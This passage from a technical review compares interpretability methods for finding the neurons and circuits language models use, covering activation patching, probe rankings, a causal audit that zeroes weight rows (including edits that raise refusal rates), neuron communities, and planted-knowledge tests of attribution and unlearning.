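A developer can look for backups by removing the units on a list and running the same method again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the distinction between living and non-living things. It removed the connections its method had selected, repeated the search, and found almost nothing in any of four models. The study notes that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many connections or appeared only with different data.

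### What the settings did to relation neurons

Seemingly minor choices can decide which units a study reports. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for units that handle a relation, such as who runs a company, regardless of the company. They ranked 835,584 neuron rows in the feed-forward blocks of Llama-2-7B by average precision and zeroed the top 3,000 for each of 12 relations. Accuracy fell for most relations, including on questions about companies or people not used in the ranking. Zeroing 3,000 random rows made little difference.

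No single cut-off suits all 12 relations. Zeroing 50 rows cut accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80 to 50 per cent, but the model still answered about 20 per cent of questions about people's occupations correctly with 50,000 rows zeroed. A top-3,000 set may therefore contain many unnecessary rows for one relation and miss many that matter for another.

The type of row mattered too. Llama's gated feed-forward block computes a neuron's activation by multiplying two terms, each with its own weight matrix. One of the terms passes through a nonlinear function. When Liu's team chose all 3,000 rows from that term's matrix, the results were similar to those for the whole block. Choosing them all from the other matrix generally had little effect.

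Liu's team also tested for units that matter only together. The model answered 103 questions correctly with the top 1,000 rows zeroed but incorrectly with the top 3,000 zeroed. When the team zeroed only the 2,000 rows ranked between those cutoffs, the model got 25 of those questions wrong. On the other 78, zeroing either part of the list alone did not cause an error. Comparing units one at a time could easily have missed this joint effect.

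Some of the same researchers re-examined the method in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). They confirmed that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations and that the choice of internal signal shapes the results. The 2025 study had found that "father" and "mother" shared 2,053 of their top 3,000 rows, and suggested that this might be because the two sets of questions were about many of the same people. The new study concluded that entanglement between relations is structural and not a by-product of shared subjects. Better examples alone will therefore not separate every pair of relations.

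Sometimes the problem was with the labels. The method had found no strong set of neurons for the relation between products and the companies that make them. Hirlimann's team found that this category mixed different kinds of knowledge, and that ablating neurons for car companies alone had a much stronger effect. Two methods that disagree about a broad category might agree better on its parts.

### Activation patching and its settings

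The results of interventions also depend on their settings, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed early on in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One of their tasks used sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Ann". Earlier work had identified many of the attention heads involved, so Zhang and Nanda could check which of them each version of patching would find. They corrupted the second "Tom" in the prompt either by replacing it with "Ann" or by adding random noise to its vector.

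For any given output score, the two kinds of corruption, noise and word replacement, identified different sets of heads. Noise also made one helpful head appear harmful, probably because it disrupted the model. Under noise, heads that normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name split it almost evenly between the two names. On a separate task, recalling facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, two to five times higher than the barely noticeable peak under word replacement.

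The choice of output score matters when a head pushes the model away from the right answer. In the prompts with a replaced name, the probability of the original answer was already down to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, too little to stand out from the other heads. The logit difference has no such floor, and using it revealed a harmful head that hadn't shown up when the score was probability.

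Zhang and Nanda's choice of which word to corrupt had one of the largest effects. When they corrupted the second "Tom", patching found at most one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they corrupted the two names at the start instead, almost every version of patching found all three. Corrupting the repeated name traces how the model determines which name is the answer, while corrupting the opening names shows where it handles the names themselves.

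Zhang and Nanda recommended word replacement and logit differences where possible, and many later studies use both. They tested models with up to 6 billion parameters, so the exact effects may differ in current models, but probability cannot fall below zero in a model of any size.

### Errors and different questions

Disagreement is evidence of error when two calculations are supposed to give the same number. For example, activation times gradient estimates the effect of zeroing a unit, but it gives C a score of 0 when the true effect is 1. Attribution patching and activation patching should also agree if they use the same prompts, units and output score. When they don't, a developer can measure the effect directly for a few units and discard any estimate that doesn't match. If one method gives very different results on two random halves of the same data, that is also a sign of error.

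Mean difference and ablation, by contrast, estimate different quantities. A scores 4 on mean difference because it responds to the concept and 0 on ablation because it has no effect on the output, so both scores are right. Likewise, E scores 0 on ablation because the output stays the same without it, and 1 on denoising because E is enough to restore the output. Averaging two such scores would not estimate either quantity.

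Two methods with the same aim can also disagree because neither is exact. The linear probe and Probeless both look for neurons that separate the classes, but Antverg and Belinkov point out that finding the best set of $k$ neurons is too hard to compute exactly. So part of the disagreement between their rankings is probably error.

Two different lists can also be equally good answers to the same question. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models copy a word from earlier in a sequence and searched for circuits, which are sets of connections that can perform a task. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits over five models and repeated runs. Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but the connections found only for one kind of word also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of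 connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Makou's team trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components. The same procedure found differences in both the connections and what they did. But keeping every outgoing connection from a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, which hid how the circuits differed.

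The redundancy case suggests how such lists can arise. A search that removes one connection at a time keeps whichever of E and F it tries to remove last, and either one is enough to explain the output. But a developer who deletes only the unit on one list will still get the same answer, because the unit on the other list also produces it.

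## Testing which ranking finds units the model uses

A developer can test which of two conflicting lists contains the units a model uses by altering the units on each list and measuring how the output changes. A probe isn't enough, because it would pick out units like B in the invented network, which predicts the concept almost perfectly even though the output doesn't depend on it. But which ranking does better can depend on how the developer alters the units.

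### Swapping probes between rankings

Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of the 768 neurons in a layer: one from a linear probe, one from the Gaussian probe's greedy search, and their own Probeless ranking. Their 156 cases covered 13 grammatical properties, such as tense and gender, in nine languages and three layers of a multilingual version of BERT.

The first experiment separated each ranking from the probe that had produced it. Both kinds of probe were tested on neurons from the top and bottom of all three rankings, and on randomly ordered neurons. In almost half of the cases, as expected, top neurons gave better results than random ones, and random ones better results than bottom ones. In the rest, one probe did better with random or even bottom neurons than the other did with its top ones. The better probe was sometimes the Gaussian one and sometimes the linear one.

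The Gaussian probe succeeded partly by memorising words. It was less selective than the linear probe on large enough sets, and it did unusually well on parts of speech, where many common words, such as pronouns, have a fixed label.

A fair comparison of rankings has to use the same probe for each. On small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, while on larger sets its own ranking was better. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both. If probing were the only test, a developer who wanted a short list of neurons would choose the Gaussian ranking.

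### Shifting neurons and zeroing them

Antverg and Belinkov then altered the top neurons and ran the later layers on the result. They did this in English, Spanish and French, for which they had software to analyse the output words. An intervention succeeded if the model produced the same dictionary word with a different grammatical value. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counted as a success, but changing it to "prepared" did not.

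They tried two interventions. One set the chosen neurons to zero. The other shifted each neuron towards its average for the opposite value:

$$h_j' = h_j+\alpha_j\,\bigl(q_j(z')-q_j(z)\bigr).$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is neuron $j$'s average activation on words with the current value, such as feminine, and $q_j(z')$ is its average activation on words with the other value. The multiplier $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreased to 0 for the lowest-ranked one.

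For Spanish gender in layer 2, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking. This changed the gender and kept the word in 37 per cent of cases, and caused errors in a further 12 per cent. Zeroing the same 50 neurons never produced the intended change and caused errors in only 1 per cent of cases. In most cases, they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output. When they zeroed more, the model mostly produced common words such as "and", or stray punctuation. Zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons sometimes worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

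Zeroing these neurons probably had little effect because the other 718 still encoded the word and its gender. The word the model had to reproduce was in its input. Someone who had tried only zeroing would have concluded that the model did not use the zeroed neurons. The shift removes evidence for one gender and adds a lot of evidence for the other. On the strength scale that Ahmad's team proposed, where +1 is the normal activation and −1 the opposite one, a shift of eight times the difference moves an average neuron to −15.

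The table shows how often the shift succeeded at the point where altering more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Property and layer | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
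| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking had the lowest success rate in seven of the nine cases reported in the main text, although it had done well under probing. Probeless had the highest rate in five cases and the linear probe in four. Probeless never needed more neurons than the others.

However, the shift gives Probeless an advantage, because it moves each neuron by a multiple of the same difference in averages that Probeless uses for its ranking. The top 50 Probeless neurons therefore move further than any other 50 neurons would. Grading a probe's ranking with another probe creates the same kind of bias. This advantage may also help explain why the linear ranking beat the Gaussian one, since the linear ranking usually shared more neurons with Probeless. It also fits the finding that Probeless neurons caused more unrelated errors. A neutral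 test would move every set of neurons by the same total distance.

### Responding to a concept and producing it

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran both kinds of test on written descriptions of neurons. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL with phrases such as "days of the week", and had scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations.

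The observational test checked whether a neuron fired on text that fitted its description and stayed silent on other text. Huang's team sampled 300 of the highest-scoring neurons. On average, a neuron fired on 64 per cent of the examples that fitted its description, and only half of the examples it fired on fitted the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The high scores did not reflect such errors because each was based on ten text samples, five of them chosen because the neuron fired strongly on them, and such a small sample rarely contains a counterexample.

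The intervention test swapped activations between prompts. For example, if a set of neurons in GPT-2 XL encodes the year, replacing their activations on "The year after 2023 is" with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024. Huang's team used tasks that depended on numbers, verb tense and locations, and intervened on growing shares of the neurons in a layer. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as random neurons. Neurons whose activations were high on the relevant words and low on other words had a far larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of these accounted for 80 per cent of the whole layer's effect.

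An activation statistic therefore identified neurons that the model used, even though its calculation doesn't use the output. It had an advantage because it was computed on the test prompts themselves. It also compared relevant words with other words, unlike the activation scores in the next experiments. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, found a similar gap for learned features. They gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the model's input, and an output score, for how clearly it affects the model's output. Few features scored highly on both. Researchers usually choose features for steering (pushing a model's output towards a concept) by looking at the text that activates them. Steering worked two to three times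 better when Arad's team discarded the features with low output scores. For example, a feature that responds to "Paris" in the input may deserve the same label as one that makes the model write "Paris", but a developer who wants to change the output needs the latter.

### Zeroing the rows a ranking calls unimportant

In July 2026, Eswar and colleagues published a larger test, which they call a causal audit. They ranked all the neuron rows of five models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Gemma-3-12B, with seven methods: weight magnitude, the pruning score Wanda, mean activation, LRP, integrated gradients, the average of the LRP and integrated gradients ranks, and a random order. For each ranking, they zeroed either the lowest- or highest-ranked rows, without retraining, and measured perplexity on ordinary text.

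Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing blindly among 10 equally likely tokens. If a ranking is right about which rows matter, zeroing its lowest rows should do little harm and zeroing its highest rows should do a lot. The team's summary measure is the validity gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{highest rows zeroed}}-\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{lowest rows zeroed}}.$$

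They also measured stability by ranking the rows from 8 text samples, ranking them again from 128, and correlating the two rankings. Stability is easy to check, so it is a tempting substitute for a causal test. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30 per cent of rows zeroed. The unedited model's perplexity is 10.6. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities.

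| Ranking | Stability | Lowest rows zeroed | Highest rows zeroed | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.2 |
| Magnitude | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.7 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| Average of the last two | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |

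Mean activation gives almost the same ranking when recalculated on new text, but removing the rows it ranks as safe raises Llama's perplexity to 139,874. That is worse than guessing at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Wanda's ranking is even more stable, and using it to remove rows does even more damage. Recalculating a ranking on new text can therefore show that it is noisy, but can't show that it finds the units the model uses.

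The raw validity gap is less informative than it looks because it consists almost entirely of differences in perplexity above about 128,000. Above that level the model no longer works, and further differences only reflect how confident it is in wrong predictions. The raw gap for mean activation is more than half the gap for integrated gradients, although one set of zeroed rows destroys the model and the other leaves it damaged but working. The log gap separates them much better.

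Eswar and colleagues argue that the gap also addresses the usual objection to zeroing, that it puts a network into states that did not occur in training. Both edits are the same size, so any general disruption should cancel when one perplexity is subtracted from the other. A random ranking should then have a gap close to zero, but in Gemma-3-12B its gap was about minus three billion. The low-end results are better evidence because they compare equally large edits directly, and only some of those edits leave the model working.

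Even with the best rankings, zeroing the units ranked as safe to remove can harm the model. Zeroing 30 per cent of the rows cut Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight standard tasks from 67 per cent to 38 with integrated gradients and to 29 with LRP. Zeroing random rows left it at 32, so LRP's better perplexity did not bring better task accuracy. With 10 per cent zeroed, accuracy was 58 per cent with integrated gradients and 33 with LRP.

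A control experiment raises another doubt about LRP. The team zeroed the same number of rows in each layer as LRP had selected, but chose them at random. Perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 for LRP's own selection. In Qwen3-8B, it was 649 for the random rows and 724 for LRP's. LRP's advantage over a fully random set could therefore come entirely from picking the right layers. Integrated gradients did identify the right rows within layers, since random rows in the same layers did much worse than its chosen rows, with a perplexity of 1,301 against 98 in Llama.

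The order of the methods also changed between models. At 30 per cent, LRP gave a lower perplexity than integrated gradients in the two smallest Llama models and a higher one in the other three. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the lowest 10 per cent by mean activation or Wanda did not change perplexity, while zeroing the gradient methods' lowest 10 per cent raised it from 19 to between 36 and 57. Mean activation evidently can identify some rows that don't matter, at least in one model.

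### Installing refusal by zeroing rows

All of these rankings order rows by their importance for ordinary text. To test rankings for a particular behaviour, Eswar and colleagues tried to make instruction-tuned models refuse more harmful requests. They started from the earlier contrast score for compliance with harmful requests and subtracted a penalty for rows that ordinary text also needs:

$$S_i = C_i-\lambda\, r_i .$$

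$C_i$ is the contrast score, $r_i$ is the row's percentile rank within its layer for next-word prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The team zeroed the rows with the highest $S_i$ and counted refusals on 500 harmful and 500 matched benign prompts.

Any damage to the chosen layers might have the same effect. Layer-matched controls test this by zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused after each edit.

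| Kind of request | Rows zeroed | Chosen by LRP | Layer-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.56 | 0.005 |

For hate, none of the three random sets produced a refusal rate above 0.39, so which rows are edited clearly matters. But the unedited model already refused 0.49 of these requests, so the edit added about 33 percentage points, less than the 54-point difference from the control.

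The medical and legal controls are weaker evidence than they appear. Zeroing a random 10 per cent of rows raised the perplexity of this model's base version to about 40,000. A control model damaged that badly probably writes nonsense, which doesn't count as a refusal. A better control would match the real edit's layers and do the same amount of general damage.

The team also tried 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and the number of rows, and reported the one that produced the most refusals while keeping perplexity and refusals of benign requests within limits. The reported rates are therefore the best of many, although neighbouring settings came within about 0.1 to 0.2 of them. Ranking rows by mean activation did not increase refusals for any of the five kinds of request, even with the same kind of search. Almost none of the rows it ranked highest had a high contrast score.

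Even the successful edits made the models much worse at other tasks. For hate and crime, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points from 51 per cent. The edited models refused at most 8 per cent of the matched benign prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts written to look harmful rose from 30 per cent to between 66 and 88 per cent. The selected rows therefore affect a broader tendency to refuse prompts that look dangerous. For medical and legal requests, the LRP edits in the table reduced the mathematics score to zero.

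The results for integrated gradients suggest that the choice of method contributed to that collapse, which Eswar's team attributes only to the number of rows these topics require. When integrated gradients was used to select 1 per cent of rows to zero, the model's refusal rates reached 0.58 for medical requests and 0.54 for legal ones, and perplexity stayed at 13. But the model also refused more of the matched benign prompts, between 9 and 10 per cent.

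No method was best everywhere, so a developer can't assume that the winner on one model will win on another. Integrated gradients installed more refusal than LRP in nine of ten cases on the two smaller Llama models. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method won some cases, and some of the differences were too small to mean much. For hate on Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0.84 and 0.82, with a sampling error of about 0.03 on each. The team links the change to layer depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, LRP's top rows for hate are mostly in middle and late layers, while those of integrated gradients lean towards early ones. In Qwen3-8B, both methods favour early layers.

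The team acknowledges another weakness in the scoring. The team selected rows by their effect on the opening words of a refusal, and the classifier that judged the answers also responds to such phrases. The edits for hate and crime carried over to a separate benchmark, where the gradient rankings produced refusal rates of 0.76 to 0.98, but the same classifier scored those answers.

### Whether agreement is evidence

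Comparing lists takes less work than running causal tests, but agreement between methods can be misleading. Fan and colleagues used voting because nobody has a list of the true neurons for most concepts, but several similar methods can outvote a better one.

Their vote matches the earlier intervention results in one respect. Probeless had the highest voting score and the Gaussian ranking had the lowest, and in Antverg and Belinkov's experiment Probeless also did well and the Gaussian ranking did badly. This agreement is modest support, given how much the shift favoured Probeless.

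The rankings in the causal audit show how similar methods can raise one another's scores in an evaluation based on agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, magnitude, Wanda and mean activation had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. LRP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.65 with each other and negative correlations with the other three. When each method's correlations with the other four are averaged, mean activation has the highest score, 0.20, and integrated gradients the lowest, −0.18. An evaluation based on agreement would therefore have ranked integrated gradients last, although it performed best of the five when the team zeroed the rows each method ranked lowest.

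Agreement may still be useful among methods that have each passed a causal test. Eswar and colleagues combined LRP and integrated gradients in three ways. The consensus ranking averages each row's two ranks, the intersection keeps only rows in the lowest 30 per cent of both methods, and the veto sets keep rows in one method's lowest 30 per cent but not the other's. Zeroing either veto set did less damage than zeroing the consensus ranking's lowest 30 per cent, and they concluded that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal.

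But the sets differ in size. The paper doesn't state the sizes, but we can estimate them from its other figures. Of the rows in the consensus ranking's lowest 30 per cent, 65.9 per cent are also in the lowest 30 per cent of both methods, so the intersection must hold about 20 per cent of all rows. That leaves about 10 per cent for each veto set. The next table compares perplexities for sets of similar size.

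| Rows zeroed | Approximate share of all rows | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| Consensus, lowest 30% | 30% | 66.1 | 187.2 |
| Consensus, lowest 20% | 20% | 30.0 | 69.1 |
| Intersection | 20% | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Consensus, lowest 10% | 10% | 16.2 | 28.8 |
| Low for LRP only | 10% | 28.0 | 63.1 |
| Low for integrated gradients only | 10% | 28.3 | 41.7 |

In both models, zeroing the veto sets does more damage than zeroing the same number of rows from the consensus ranking. The veto sets' apparent advantage came from zeroing only a third as many rows.

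The intersection does better than the consensus ranking even at equal size, which supports the idea that agreement identifies rows that are safe to remove. But nearly all the rows in the consensus ranking's lowest 5 per cent should also be in the intersection, and zeroing those alone raised Llama's perplexity to 12.6. It would be strange if zeroing them together with three times as many other rows did less damage, so the actual intersection may have been smaller than its definition implies.

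For refusal, the two methods' top lists overlap by only 3 to 6 per cent, so a consensus ranking has little agreement to use. On Llama-3.1-8B, the consensus ranking still came first for crime and medical requests, but it came last of the three gradient rankings for legal requests. Agreement is a poor guide here to which method to trust, because either one can pick rows that work.

### Eight scores for groups of neurons

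A comparison from November 2026 used far more data and no predefined concepts. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues looked for groups of feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together on many prompts.

1. For each prompt, score every neuron and keep the top five in each layer.
2. Link neurons that appear together more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
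3. Divide the resulting network into groups, which the team calls communities, of at most 128 neurons.
4. On new prompts, test whether a group is necessary and sufficient within some of its layers.

The tests measure KL divergence, which is zero when an intervention leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as the probabilities change more. A group of neurons counts as necessary if zeroing it causes a divergence of at least 0.7. It counts as sufficient if zeroing the other neurons in the same layers, except a few that are important on a large share of prompts, causes a divergence of at most 0.2. A third test checks that the layers affect the output on that prompt, because any group would look sufficient in a layer that had no effect.

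Shilov and colleagues repeated the search with eight different scores in the first step. They counted the share of about 850,000 prompts for which at least one group passed all three tests.

| Score | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
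| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Groups with neurons shuffled between them | 2.91% |

Groups found from activations alone did no better than shuffled groups. Groups found with any score that used a gradient did at least twice as well as the shuffled ones, and multiplying the gradient by the activation worked best. The choice of which output to differentiate mattered much less.

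The result agrees with the causal audit, but neither test includes a contrastive activation statistic such as Probeless, so the poor results count only against raw activation. The tests also measure changes in the model's next-token probabilities, which favors scores calculated from those probabilities.

At 10 per cent coverage, most prompts have no explanation of this kind. The method may have missed some groups, and many computations may not depend on a small group of neurons. The scoring and the tests are also limited to the last token of each prompt.

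Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, a public benchmark with four tasks and five models, to make comparisons like these repeatable. One part scores methods for finding the components and connections that perform a task, and attribution methods and learned masks did best there. The other part scores methods for finding the features of an activation vector that carry a particular variable. The best method there learns the relevant directions from labelled interventions, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Methods that take the output into account therefore did better on this benchmark too, and switching from neurons to learned features isn't enough on its own to find the right units.

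Shilov's team also tested a group of six neurons in six layers that makes Llama-3.1-8B follow the word "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Zeroing all six changed the prediction on most prompts, with a median divergence of 4.99. The median divergence was only 0.053 when the team kept those six and four generally active neurons and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers.

The team then tested every subset of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers still zeroed. The strongest neuron alone restored most of the prediction, reducing the average divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Yet removing any single neuron from the full group, including the strongest, made almost no difference. In this setting, ablating one neuron at a time would give all six scores near zero, although together they control the choice of word. By contrast, in a group that copies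 names from earlier in the prompt, removing one of the neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

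## Testing the methods on knowledge planted in known weights

Interventions can't serve as ground truth for other attribution methods, because an intervention is itself an attribution method. Suppose a developer grades integrated gradients by how many of its top neurons also score highly when ablated one at a time. In the invented network with the backup units E and F, ablation scores both at zero, so a method that correctly listed them would get a lower grade. This kind of grading measures only how far two methods agree, and Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call it circular in *LACUNA*.

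To plant knowledge in a model, a researcher chooses some weights, usually at random, and trains only those weights on information the model has never seen. The choice doesn't depend on any attribution method, so the researcher can compare the weights that any method identifies with the weights that the training changed. The researcher can also give an unlearning method the true list of weights to measure how much perfect attribution would help.

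### Recovering planted neurons

In 2023, Chang and colleagues planted knowledge in language models for the first systematic comparison of attribution methods on memorised text. They chose 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models whose training data ended earlier. For each sentence, they picked 1 per cent of the value vectors in the feed-forward blocks at random and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They repeated the experiment with 0.1 per cent. They ran five methods on each trained model and calculated recall, the share of the trained vectors that a method identified.

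The five methods were two learned masks (Hard Concrete and Slimming), integrated gradients, zeroing one neuron at a time, and activation size multiplied by the length of the neuron's value vector.

A deletion test used passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training. Chang's team zeroed the neurons on a method's list for a passage, then measured how many tokens the model still got right in that passage and in other memorised passages. The table gives the results for Pythia-2.8B, the largest model on which the team ran all five methods. The recall columns use lists as long as the planted set. The deletion columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell when the team zeroed 0.5 per cent of the neurons.

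| Method | Recall, 1% planted | Recall, 0.1% planted | Target passage | Other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34% | 49% | 53 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 37% | 48% | 45 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 12% | 18% | 30 | 2.1 |
| Zeroing one at a time | 11% | 17% | 26 | 2.5 |
| Activation size | 8% | 22% | 26 | 6.1 |
| Random | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every method beat chance by a wide margin, but even the learned masks missed half or more of the planted neurons. Longer lists include more of the planted neurons, but also many wrong ones. When knowledge was planted in 1 per cent of Pythia-6.9B's neurons, Hard Concrete's top 5 per cent contained 76 per cent of them, so only about 15 per cent of that list was correct.

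Some of the misses may not be errors because, as Chang's team points out, the model need not use every weight that was trained. Recall rose when the team trained a tenth as many neurons, even though chance recall fell tenfold. This would be expected if the model barely used many of the neurons in the larger sets. Some false inclusions may not be errors either, since reciting a new sentence also requires older neurons that handle grammar and spelling.

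The learned masks did best on both the planting and deletion tests. The order of the other methods was less stable, although the team concluded that the two tests rank the methods in the same order. With 0.1 per cent of neurons planted, activation size found more of them than integrated gradients in both Pythia models, but integrated gradients deleted more of the memorised text. Zeroing neurons one at a time did much worse than the learned masks at deletion, even though the deletion test also works by zeroing. The effect of zeroing a single neuron was again a poor guide to the effect of zeroing several together.

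Integrated gradients looks like the most specific method in the table, but it also deleted less than the learned masks, so a fairer comparison holds deletion constant. In Pythia-2.8B, Hard Concrete cut accuracy on the target by 29 points and on other passages by 3.7, using 0.1 per cent of the neurons. Integrated gradients used 0.5 per cent and cut accuracy by 30 points on the target and 2.1 on other passages. In Pythia-6.9B, integrated gradients lost this advantage. At similar levels of deletion, accuracy on other passages fell by 3.8 points with Hard Concrete and 4.9 with integrated gradients.

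No method found neurons that served one passage alone. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the neurons Hard Concrete selected for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and the effects of zeroing the neurons for poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped. Chang's team suggests that the method may fail to isolate the right neurons, or that the model may use shared neurons for related texts, in which case no method could isolate neurons for just one. The deletion test can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows where ordinary training stored the passages.

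The memorised text was also spread over many layers. Zeroing a fixed number of neurons across 47 layers of GPT-2 XL erased more of a passage than zeroing the same number in any single layer except one of the lowest, and zeroing neurons in that layer also damaged every other passage.

### Unlearning in the true region and in a random one

Finding the neurons that hold planted knowledge helps remove it only if editing them works better than editing other neurons. Lee and colleagues tested this with a form of unlearning that trains the chosen weights to make the target answers less likely. Stronger training removes more of the target knowledge but also does more damage to the model, so comparing methods at an arbitrary stopping point can favour either one.

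Their measures account for this trade-off. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model completes correctly by itself, given the shortest opening that lets it do so. If it needs the first four tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.6. Forget strength is 1 minus the average extraction strength on the facts to remove, and retain strength is the average on the facts to keep. Lee's team blends the weights from before unlearning, $\theta_{\text{before}}$, with those from after it, $\theta_{\text{after}}$:

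$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives a series of models that forget more and more. The team plots retain strength against forget strength and takes the area under the curve. A larger area means less damage for the same amount of forgetting. Their other measure, MU95, is the forgetting score at the blend where the model's general utility has fallen to 95 per cent of its original level. These scores are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

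The team first tried three existing attribution methods on TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious authors. One used activation size, as in Chang's study. MemFlex selects vectors whose gradients are large on the facts to remove and point in a different direction from the gradients on the facts to keep. WAGLE multiplies weights by their gradients and subtracts a penalty for interference with retained facts. Each method selected 10 per cent of the value vectors, and the team then updated only those vectors, using the same unlearning loss for every method.

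| Vectors updated | Area, Llama-3.1-8B | Area, OLMo-2-7B | MU95, Llama | MU95, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | **0.529** | **0.582** | **−14.9** | **−14.1** |
| Activation size | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.8 | −14.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −16.0 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.6 | −15.2 |

Random vectors did best on every measure. To bring Llama close to complete forgetting, they needed a learning rate six times as high as the one used for vectors chosen by activation size or WAGLE, so the attribution methods had probably found influential vectors. But changing influential vectors also disturbs the knowledge that the developer wants to keep, which may explain why random vectors did better.

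Lee's team had adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to score value vectors, which could have put those methods at a disadvantage. The team therefore also ran WAGLE in its original form, which scores single weights and updates the top 80 per cent, but updating a random 80 per cent again worked slightly better. This check is weak because a random 80 per cent of the weights will include about 80 per cent of those WAGLE selects.

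All three methods might simply have missed the right vectors, so the team planted the facts.

1. Train the model on the facts to keep, using all its weights.
2. Choose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and train only these on the facts to remove.
3. Unlearn those facts by updating either the true region or another random 10 per cent of vectors that doesn't overlap with it.

Four unlearning losses, two models and two measures gave 16 comparisons, each averaged over five random seeds. The true region did better in nine and the random region in seven, and no difference was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3). With one loss, for example, the area on Llama was 0.619 for the true region and 0.625 for the random one. A repeat with invented phone numbers and email addresses gave 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the random one, and this difference was not significant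 either.

With five seeds, a benefit of 0.01 to 0.02 could have gone unnoticed, because the areas typically varied by that much between seeds. A benefit of about 0.04, as large as the gap between random vectors and MemFlex in the first experiment, would probably have shown up.

The losses may have been too indirect to benefit from the right location, since they specify only what the model should output. To test this, Lee's team trained each region to make every feed-forward block produce the same output as in the step 1 model, which had never seen the facts to remove. Training the random region reproduced those outputs about as well as training the true one.

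In all the random-region runs, the planted vectors kept the exact values that had stored the facts, so the training must have changed other vectors in ways that cancelled or overrode them. This counts as forgetting under Lee's measures, but the team did not test whether further training would bring the facts back.

### Personal data in scattered weights

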